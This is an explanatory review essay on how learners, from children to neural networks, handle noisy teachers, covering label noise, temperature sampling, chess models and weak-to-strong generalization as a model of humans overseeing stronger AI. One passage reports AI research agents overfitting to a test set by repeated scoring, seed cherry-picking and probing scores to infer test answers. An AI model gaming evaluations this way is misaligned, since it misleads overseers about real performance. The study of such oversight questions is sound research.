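Memorizing words won't help with lawful variation, where the same speaker uses the same word in different ways. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages provide insights into how communication systems are shaped by learning, use, and transmission* gives the example of the English plural, which sounds like "s" in "cats", "z" in "dogs" and "iz" in "horses", depending on the sound before it. Word choice also varies with social setting. Few people would use "gob" and "oral cavity" in the same conversation, and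 a listener can infer something about the speaker and the occasion from the choice.

A learner who always used the most common plural sound would get many words wrong, while one who noticed the preceding sound could follow a strict rule without errors. But even when variation follows rules, the context often doesn't determine which form a speaker will use. Suppose adults drop the last consonant of words like "west" 60% of the time in casual talk and 20% in formal talk. If a child hears equal amounts of both, the overall rate is 40%, so a child who maximizes, always choosing the more common form, would never drop it. A child who maximizes separately in each setting would always drop it in casual talk and never in formal talk. Neither child would sound like the adults. To match them, a child has to learn that the rule specifies how often to drop the consonant in each setting.

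Children eventually learn many patterns like this, and Perkins and Hunter describe two views of how. On the first, which Austin and her co-workers favour, young children regularize most strongly at the start, perhaps by adopting the most frequent form, and later add the other forms and the conditions for using them. On the second, children can tell from early on which variation belongs to the language and which doesn't. For example, a child learning basic word order could expect some sentences to have objects and others not to, and still treat a misplaced object as noise. Perkins and Hunter's learner works this way, and a version of it could also consider grammars like that of Spanish, which allows subjects before or after the verb.

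The experiments in which children regularized less when something predicted the variation fit the second view, but they don't rule out the first, because the children had already had time to learn the pattern when the researchers tested them. Testing children repeatedly from the first minutes of exposure would better distinguish the two views.

### Error, exception or variation?

A child might hear a parent say "went" many times and "goed" four times. "Goed" may be a mistake, a joke, a form used with babies, or another past tense of "go".

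A child who looks for something that the four occasions have in common will nearly always find it. If a feature is present half the time, such as the parent standing up, the chance that it is present for all four uses or absent for all four is one in eight. A child who checked 24 unrelated features would find about three that seemed to explain "goed" by accident. To avoid this, the child has to already expect that some features, such as the formality of the occasion, the listener or the next sound, can matter in language and that most others can't.

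If no plausible feature explains when each form is used, the child still has to decide whether "goed" is a slip or a free variant of "went". A child who expects a verb to have only one past tense has reason to treat "goed" as a slip. To keep "went" despite the "-ed" rule, the child also has to expect that individual words can have their own forms. Otherwise, "went" would look like a mistake that speakers make much more often than "goed".

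If the parent *always* said "goed", none of these expectations would help. The form would belong to one word, appear in every setting and follow the general rule, as a correct form would. The child could learn that it was wrong only from someone else.

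## Do neural networks reproduce a teacher's noise or remove it?

A standard neural network has no built-in bias toward one past tense per verb. If it learned from a parent who sometimes said "goed", the ordinary objective would train it to give "went" and "goed" the same probabilities as the parent did. That objective alone therefore can't explain how a network becomes more accurate than its teacher. The improvement may come from how people select the network's outputs, or from which patterns it learns first.

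### Why training favours matching

Suppose that a teacher produces an output $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and the network gives that output probability $q(y)$. Each time the teacher produces $y$, the network incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 q(y)$, which is small if the network gave $y$ a high probability. The average penalty is called the *cross-entropy*, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

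The network can't affect the teacher's entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the network's probabilities equal the teacher's. The best possible score therefore goes to a network that matches. With a 70/30 teacher, the penalties are:

| Network's probability for the main form | Average penalty in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.10 |
| 99% | 2.00 |
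| 100% | infinite |

A maximizer always chooses this teacher's most frequent output, so it guesses the next output correctly more often than a matcher does. It still gets the worst score here because cross-entropy penalizes a learner for ruling out outputs that the teacher sometimes produces.

This argument assumes that the network is trained on the same kind of input many times. If each photograph appears once, with one label, the network gets the lowest penalty on its training data by giving that label a probability of 100%, even if the label is wrong. A network that fits this data perfectly has therefore memorized every error in it.

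### From matching to maximizing

A low temperature can make a network that matches behave more like a maximizer. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_T(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z q(z)^{1/T}}$$

A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84/16. A temperature of 0.25 raises them to the fourth power, which gives about 97/3. The same calculation for other teachers shows how much depends on whether the right form is in the lead:

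| Teacher's usage | Right at $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=0.25$ | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form 70%, one wrong form 30% | 70% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| Right form 40%, one wrong form 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| Right form 40%, three wrong forms 20% each | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change what the network has learned. The network still contains the teacher's proportions, much as the adults who nearly always used the same name for an object could still report that it had two names.

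### Learning chess from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on chess. Using games from the website Lichess, they trained three models of about 50 million parameters each to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

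At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded the best players in their data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the best players in its own data.

The researchers studied 100 games by the model with the lowest cap to see where the improvement came from. Compared with a temperature of 1, a near-zero temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. These results make sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder.

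It works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the bad move is the most common one, and at a low temperature the model will play it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player.

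The moves in their data did become less varied as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions that came up often, mainly openings and endgames. Variety is also an imperfect guide. A teacher who is right 40% of the time and makes one particular mistake the other 60% is more varied than a teacher who is right 70% of the time and makes one particular mistake the other 30%, and is much worse to learn from.

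None of the three models got far past 1500, but *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a newer chess model, gives some evidence that models this small can play much better without seeing a board. Its base model outplayed the 1500-capped model by 363 rating points, but outplayed another model of that size, which also read games character by character, by only 166. This suggests that the data held the 1500-capped model back, though the two same-sized models may have differed in other ways.

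Better teachers don't always produce a better student. *CHSM8* also reports on versions of its model fine-tuned on the games of 14 leading players, past and present. The ratings of these versions stayed within 40 points of the base model's, which was about 1886.

### Teachers who know different things

A model can also exceed its teachers by learning different things from each of them. Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer are always right about their own field and always wrong about the other's. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that matches the distribution of answers in that text will be right 90% of the time in both fields, while each expert is right in only one. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the expert who is right writes most of the text in each field.

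Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts, each of whom knew only 1% or 10% of a set of invented facts. When enough experts wrote mostly about what they knew, a model trained on their writing gave answers that were nearly all correct, even though the experts shared misconceptions about other topics.

They also asked questions that required combining two facts, when no single expert knew both. A one-billion-parameter model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. The model did more than remove noise, because no expert had written the right answers to these questions.

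But if the teachers share a mistake and nobody writes more often from better knowledge, a majority vote won't correct it. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes $N$ answers are worth if their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If answers have a correlation of 0.3, eight of them are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and even a million to only about 3.3. Repeated answers from one model can be much more correlated. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models answered each question three times at a temperature of 0.7. The median correlation between a model's repeated answers was 1.00, and majority voting hardly reduced errors. An engineer who uses one weaker model to label data therefore can't expect to remove most of its mistakes by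 asking it again.

### Memorizing wrong labels

Image networks usually train on one label per photograph, so they could memorize each labelling error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in a set of photographs with random choices from its ten categories. A standard network still learned to reproduce every label in its training data. It labelled about 10% of new photographs correctly, which is chance, compared with 86% when it learned from the true labels.

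Most of the networks memorized the labels even when trained with a weight penalty. When only some of the labels were random, the networks learned all of those too, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes these results to mean that a network's architecture alone can't explain why it does well on new data.

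But Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks that classified handwritten digits with above 90% accuracy, even with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. In that mixture, a digit gets the right label about 10.9% of the time and each wrong label 9.9% of the time.

The two experiments added noise in different ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so more noise meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct examples and added wrong ones, usually by repeating an image with a different label. A network can't fit several labels for the same image, so the best it can do is match their proportions. Its most likely answer is then the right one. (Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because using different images for the wrong labels made almost no difference.)

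Heavy noise also requires more data. With 10 random labels for every correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct examples to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

How much noise a network can tolerate depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when errors are spread evenly, certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy with enough data, as long as the error rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this limit is 90%. If every error goes to the same wrong class, however, the right label is no longer more common than the wrong one once the error rate reaches 50%, regardless of the number of classes. This fits Rolnick's result with skewed labels, where accuracy held up until one wrong label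 was nearly as common as the right one.

### Shared patterns come first

A network that can memorize errors may still learn shared patterns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks from different random starting points. After one pass through real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong, which suggests the easy examples shared patterns. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

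In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs with 40% of the labels randomly changed. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled photographs, but it later memorized the wrong labels. They proved that the same two stages occur even in a simple linear classifier.

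Suppose 100 photographs of cats include 60 labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog". At first the network gives both labels a probability of 50% for every photograph. Each photograph changes the network in proportion to the gap between its label and the network's prediction. All the gaps start at 0.5, so the network moves toward "cat" because the "cat" labels have a total effect of $60\times0.5=30$, compared with $40\times0.5=20$ for the "dog" labels.

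As the probability of "cat" rises, the gaps shrink for the correct labels and grow for the wrong ones. The two totals are equal when "cat" reaches 60%, because $60\times0.4=40\times0.6$. If the network could only use features that all cats share, it would stop there. Its probabilities would match the proportions of the labels, and its most likely answer would always be "cat". But a large network can also use details of individual photographs. The mislabelled photographs now have the largest gaps, so further training uses those details to fit their wrong labels.

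Engineers can therefore reduce memorization by stopping training early. Liu and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that pulls the network towards its own earlier predictions. Both approaches assume that the early predictions are mostly right. If 60 of the 100 cats had been labelled "dog", the network would have learned "dog" first, and either approach would have preserved that mistake.

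### Learning from flawed reasoning

Recent language models are often trained on worked solutions, which can contain both good and bad steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compare this problem with children's regularization of inconsistent input, and cite Simon's case. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on a 27-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the solutions were deliberately nonsensical, with invented formulas and false lemmas.

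| Completely flawed solutions | Student's accuracy on 500 new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the student tolerates moderate errors, because it scored 17% both when 25% of its training solutions were flawed and when it trained on correct solutions written by people. But the flawed solutions lowered its score by five percentage points compared with correct solutions from the same teacher. The student was much less robust to errors than Rolnick's digit networks. Each problem came with few solutions, and one model wrote all the flawed ones, so bad reasoning had less chance to cancel out.

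Solutions with accidental mistakes were more useful. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same student reached 40% after training only on model-written solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 29% after training on correct human solutions. The researchers examined ten solutions with wrong answers from another set of problems and found that six had only minor faults, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor measure of how much noise a solution contains. The model-written solutions were also closer to what the student would have written itself, which may have made them easier to learn from than the human ones.

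### Comparisons with people

Networks that learn a small language from scratch may reproduce the variation in their input more closely than people do. In *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021) trained chains of small networks to describe routes on a grid, with phrases such as "up 2 left 3". The first network learned from a random mixture of three grammars. After 20 generations, the proportions of the grammars had barely changed, though a growing number of sentences fitted none of them. When the original speakers randomly left out 10% of a language's markers, the language became unintelligible before it became regular.

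Guo and colleagues found the opposite with chains of larger language models, whose verbs became more regular over ten generations. The difference could come from those models' earlier training on an enormous amount of English text, or from their sampling settings, which favoured common words.

A network's size may also affect how regular its language becomes. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that when networks develop their own languages, those with smaller internal layers develop more regular ones, as "less is more" would predict. But in Rolnick's experiments, larger networks were more robust to wrong labels. So reducing a network's capacity may make it more consistent without making it more correct.

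To compare language models directly with people, Ma and Xu gave two OpenAI models a written version of the nine-noun language. The models read 13 short paragraphs containing the nouns, then filled in the plurals of six new nouns. Their weights did not change, so they had to generalize from the examples in that text.

| Use of "ka" | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
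|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |

Ma and Xu describe o3-mini's behaviour as probability matching, like the adults'. Its averages did match, but in individual runs it tended to use "ka" nearly always or nearly never. A probability-matching learner would have mixed the forms within each run.

GPT-4o was more like the children in that it used "ka" far less when most nouns were exceptions. But it didn't reliably use "ka" even when most nouns were regular, and it never identified "ka" as the regular marker when asked about the pattern. The researchers ran it at a temperature of 0 with only three paragraph orders, so the 15 runs per condition may amount to little more than three independent ones.

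The experiment is also a limited test of whether models remove noise, because each familiar noun always had the same plural. A better test would give current models markers that vary unpredictably on the same noun, as in the experiments where young children regularized most strongly.

*Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2026) argues that networks for *inflection*, which turn a verb like "wipe" into a form like "wiped", produce irregular forms too readily, whereas children hardly ever make errors like "wope". The networks also generalize poorly when the data contain only a few forms of each word, and they don't develop in the same order as children. The article attributes these tendencies to this class of networks rather than to a lack of progress, because older networks had the same problems and newer ones still do, despite being much more accurate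 overall.

However, neural networks don't all make the same errors. The language models that Guo and colleagues repeatedly retrained made the opposite kind, regularizing "wrung" to "wringed".

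## When does a strong model outperform the weaker model that labels its data?

The networks that classified digits and photographs had to learn their tasks only from faulty labels. A large language model has an advantage because it has already learned about science, chess and much else in pretraining. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much this helps when the labels come from a weaker model. They used the weaker model as a stand-in for people, to study whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

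### The experiment

For each task, the researchers divided examples with known answers into two sets and trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct answers to the first set. This weak teacher then labelled the second set.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

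All the models were early relatives of GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest.

The third model's accuracy serves as a ceiling. *Performance gap recovered* is the student's gain over its teacher as a share of the largest gain it could have made:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling model, or half of the gap. A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

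This measure makes a tiny gain look large when the gap is small. A student that improves from 70% to 71% under a ceiling of 72% has also recovered half the gap. The measure also ignores what the student could do before training. If the student in the first example could already get 70% right without any labels, only five of its 15 points came from the training.

### Language, chess and human preferences

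The researchers turned 22 standard language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is correct. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was tiny compared with the student, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to find the best next move. Students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their teachers, but close to nothing with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some did worse after training on a much weaker teacher's moves than the same model did with no training, so a student can outperform its teacher even when the training has made it worse.

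The method did worst at *reward modelling*, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots, so this task also had the most direct practical use. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was nearly as large as the student.

Burns and colleagues suspected that pretrained models don't naturally represent this kind of comparison, so they first trained the student to predict the text of unrated chatbot conversations. This raised the share recovered by about 10–20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same training. For chess, a chain of teachers worked better, each labelling data for a slightly larger model. The chain helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

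### Rewarding the student's confidence

An ordinary student is trained to match its teacher's labels, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards it for being confident in its own answers. For a question with two answers, let $w$ be the probability that the teacher gives to "true", and let $s$ be 1 if the student currently favours "true" and 0 if it favours "false". Training then pulls the student's probability towards

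$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,s.$$

Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. With $\alpha=0$, training pulls the student down towards 30%. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=82.5\%$, so training slightly strengthens the student's original answer.

The researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training. That value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, which happens after about 13% of training for the largest students, the target is always on the same side as the student's current answer. The teacher's label for an example can then weaken that answer but can't reverse it. (To stop the student from giving the same answer to everything, they set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "true". They could do this because they had balanced the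 data.)

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. The term also had little effect or did some harm when teacher and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

The extra term contains no information about which answers are right. Like the method that Liu and colleagues used on mislabelled photographs, it works only if the student's early predictions are mostly correct.

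### Do students copy their teachers' errors?

A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The confidence term reduced copying further. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

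Copying also increased with training time. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall, sometimes before the student had seen every example once. Students at that stage were still seeing new examples, so they were probably learning general patterns in their teachers' errors. The photograph networks, by contrast, lost accuracy by memorizing the wrong labels of particular pictures. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, an ordinary student would learn to imitate its teacher perfectly.

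If the researchers had stopped training at the best moment, students would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers. When they used agreement with the teacher's labels to decide when to stop, they got only about a third of this benefit.

### Same accuracy, different errors

The researchers also varied the teacher's errors while keeping its accuracy the same, because the earlier results don't show what would have happened if it had made different mistakes.

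In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of some science questions. Each representation was a long list of numbers. The teacher could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's judgements exactly, and it hardly improved on them. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of these at random to match the teacher's accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels.

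They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a teacher that used 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

Experiments with full language models tested several kinds of error on three datasets. Some sets of labels had wrong answers on random questions, others on the longest or shortest questions, and others on the questions that a student trained on correct labels found hardest or easiest. Every set was as accurate as the real teacher's labels, but the share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them very quickly. With the real teacher's errors, students often improved at first, then began to copy the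 errors.

So a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well its student will do. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) reach the same conclusion mathematically for a simple class of learners. In their example, two sets of teachers have the same average error, but one set leaves the student with twice as much error as the other.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made the teacher's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's opinion and asked the student what it thought. On average, students then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered about 5% instead of 80%. The students had the same knowledge as before, but copying the teacher's answer had become the easiest thing to learn.

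This result matters for the original question about people supervising AI. These students had no pretraining in imitating small models, but developers pretrain language models on an enormous amount of human writing. A future model may easily predict what a person would say, including their mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines real teachers' errors, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. Students gained more from training when their own mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

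They also looked at questions that the teacher got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 72% of these right. On questions where the teacher was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, it got 42% right. The researchers take this as evidence that students also learn new things from their teachers. Some of this result may be luck, because two training runs of the same model often disagree on questions the model finds hard.

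### Learning which labels to trust

If a student can't remove systematic errors by itself, engineers can try to remove them first. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the teacher's internal state as it finishes an answer and estimate whether the answer is right. They then trained students only on the labels with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of general-knowledge questions:

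| | OLMo2, 1-billion-parameter teacher and 13-billion student | Qwen3, 0.6-billion teacher and 14-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen labels from the teacher | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on trusted labels from the teacher | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

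Both students were far better than their teachers before training on any labels. By Burns and colleagues' measure, a student at that point would already have recovered about 80% of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's performance before this training. Filtering raised the OLMo2 student's improvement from 12% to 96% of what correct labels would have achieved, and the Qwen3 student's from 87% to 101%.

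On chess puzzles, the largest Qwen3 student scored 44% with trusted labels and 40% with the same number of correct labels. This advantage came mostly from which puzzles the filter chose. About 95% of the trusted labels were correct, and when the researchers corrected the rest, the student still scored nearly 44%. The OLMo2 models did less well at chess with trusted labels, and the largest student scored 42% with them and 55% with correct labels.

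In a chain where each student became the next one's teacher, the final student reached 48% with filtering and 39% without it.

Training the filter requires correct answers. These can come from a different dataset, but the filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. So these students had outside evidence about when the teacher could be trusted, which Burns's students did not have.

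### Unfamiliar data

Burns and colleagues trained each teacher on the same kind of data that it later labelled, but in practice people may have to judge material that is new to them. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 sets of photographs, each with a different kind of distortion. On 11 of the 19 sets, the student did worse than its teacher.

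A similar problem occurred with wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Students recovered an average of only 2% of the gap on these images, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. The confidence term raised the average to just 3%. Unfamiliar data was less harmful for product reviews by new reviewers, where three different students recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap.

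Teachers trained from different random starting points varied more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Jeon and colleagues therefore gave each student several teachers and let it learn how much weight to put on each. Training began with the examples on which all the teachers agreed. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best teacher, although it was never given the correct answers. With three teachers, the average share of the gap recovered on the three image tasks rose to 16%, a clear improvement.

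### AI agents look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The student model had to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, as in the reward modelling experiments that had gone badly in 2023. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion.

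Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of their methods used the student's own knowledge to judge the teacher's labels. One kept the half of the labels that best met its criteria, such as whether examples that the student represents similarly had the same label, and recovered 75%. Comparing similar examples should catch isolated mistakes, but it would miss mistakes that the teacher makes across a whole group of them. Another method estimated how the teacher's error rate varied from example to example, combined this with the student's answers from before training, and recovered 78%.

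The 97% figure probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking how the score changed.

New tasks provide a better check, and the agents' best method also worked for judging mathematics and computer code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained answers were much poorer. The researchers then tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They attribute this to how they asked the model for its preferences, which gave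 signals too weak to correct the labels.

### How this differs from a child with imperfect parents

All these students had encountered many of the relevant concepts before their teachers labelled anything. Burns and colleagues think it likely, for example, that GPT-4's pretraining text included science questions much like the ones in their tests. The teacher's labels may then do little more than show the student which task to perform. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) supports this view. Its method ignores outside labels and searches for answers that are consistent with one another according to the model. The method matched or exceeded training on human labels.

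Simon could not have learned the signs of ASL this way. He may have already had expectations about what languages are like, but he had to learn the forms from his parents.

A model may not use a concept it already has. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels, or only labels for easier tasks. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent in the model. No method was reliable across all the tests.

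Burns and colleagues also tested a student that could not have seen the answers beforehand, an image model trained on pictures without category labels. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations, using labels from an older, weaker network. The teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. This is somewhat closer to a child's position, though the student had already seen a great many pictures of the things it had to name.

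The labels also carry more information than a parent's speech or signing does. In the language tasks, each label was a probability, so the student could distinguish an answer the teacher was 55% sure of from one it was 99% sure of. When Simon's parents used the wrong handshape for a vehicle, he could not tell from the sign itself how sure they were.

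## Why would a strong student fail to copy its teacher's errors?

Burns and colleagues trained ordinary students only to match their teachers' labels, and most still did better than their teachers. This is puzzling because a strong model can presumably represent anything a weak one can. With enough labels, we might expect it to copy the teacher, errors included, because that would fit the labels best.

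Demski (2025), in a LessWrong post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, raises this objection and answers it by comparing the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most typos make a sentence ungrammatical, so the reader can't learn the typos as rules and instead learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. This is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because a Bayesian learner normally does best when one of its hypotheses fits the data well, but this reader benefits from having no hypothesis that fits the typos.

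A student can also be larger than its teacher without being able to imitate it. In Demski's example, a weak model is undecided between two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If we sample one flip at a time from this model, we get a mixture such as HTTHT. A strong model could contain both hypotheses and many others, but still not the hypothesis of a fair coin. (One reader objected that such a teacher would produce all heads or all tails. That's true of a single long sample, but the labels for weak-to-strong training come from many separate samples.)

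Demski is still puzzled by one part of this, because a reader who can't predict individual typos might treat them as random noise and make typos at about the same rate. But a student that always gives its most probable answer leaves out the noise, as the chess models did at a low temperature.

### Errors the student can't express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the idea behind the textbook into a theorem. Their models predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Pretraining gives each model a way of representing its inputs, and fine-tuning then picks one function of that representation from a set of candidates. The student picks the candidate closest to the teacher's labels. If error and disagreement are both average squared differences, then

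$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{teacher's error}-\text{disagreement between student and teacher}.$$

This requires two assumptions about the student's set of candidate functions. The set has to contain the target, which is the function that gives the correct answers. It also has to be *convex*, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it.

With only two inputs, we can draw each model as a point in the plane, using its two predictions as coordinates. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. To keep the numbers simple, the table adds the squared differences instead of averaging them:

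| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.3) | 0.10 | (1.1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| (1.3, 0) | 0.09 | (1.3, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |

The student is the point on the axis nearest the teacher, so it keeps the teacher's horizontal error but not its vertical error. The teacher at (1.3, 0) is slightly more accurate than the other teacher, but its student has nine times the error of the other student. Simon's wrong handshape for vehicles was a horizontal error in this sense, since nothing prevented him from learning it.

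The proof is essentially Pythagoras' theorem. If the student is the point in a convex set closest to the teacher, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to target is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

Without convexity, the student can do worse than its teacher. Suppose the student can represent only the target and the point (1.2, 0.5). The teacher, at (1.1, 0.3), is closer to that point than to the target, so training selects that point, and the student's error is 0.29 compared with the teacher's 0.10.

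The student also does worse if it can't represent the target. If the target is (1, 0.5) and the student is again confined to the axis, the teacher at (1.1, 0.3) has an error of 0.05 and the student has an error of 0.26. Disagreement with the teacher is a good sign only if the student can represent the target. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles of two networks so that the better one taught the worse one. The disagreement then roughly equalled the accuracy the student *lost*.

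With the networks in their normal roles, the student's gain closely matched its disagreement with the teacher, both on artificial data and when predicting the properties of molecules. The theorem also suggests choosing between several students by taking the one with the lowest value of teacher's error minus disagreement. This picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. But that value is supposed to be an upper limit on the student's error, and it was often too low. In one case it was −0.89, though a squared error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The real students evidently couldn't represent the target exactly, or didn't have enough data to find the best candidate.

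*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the original theorem, which doesn't cover classification, to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student average several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

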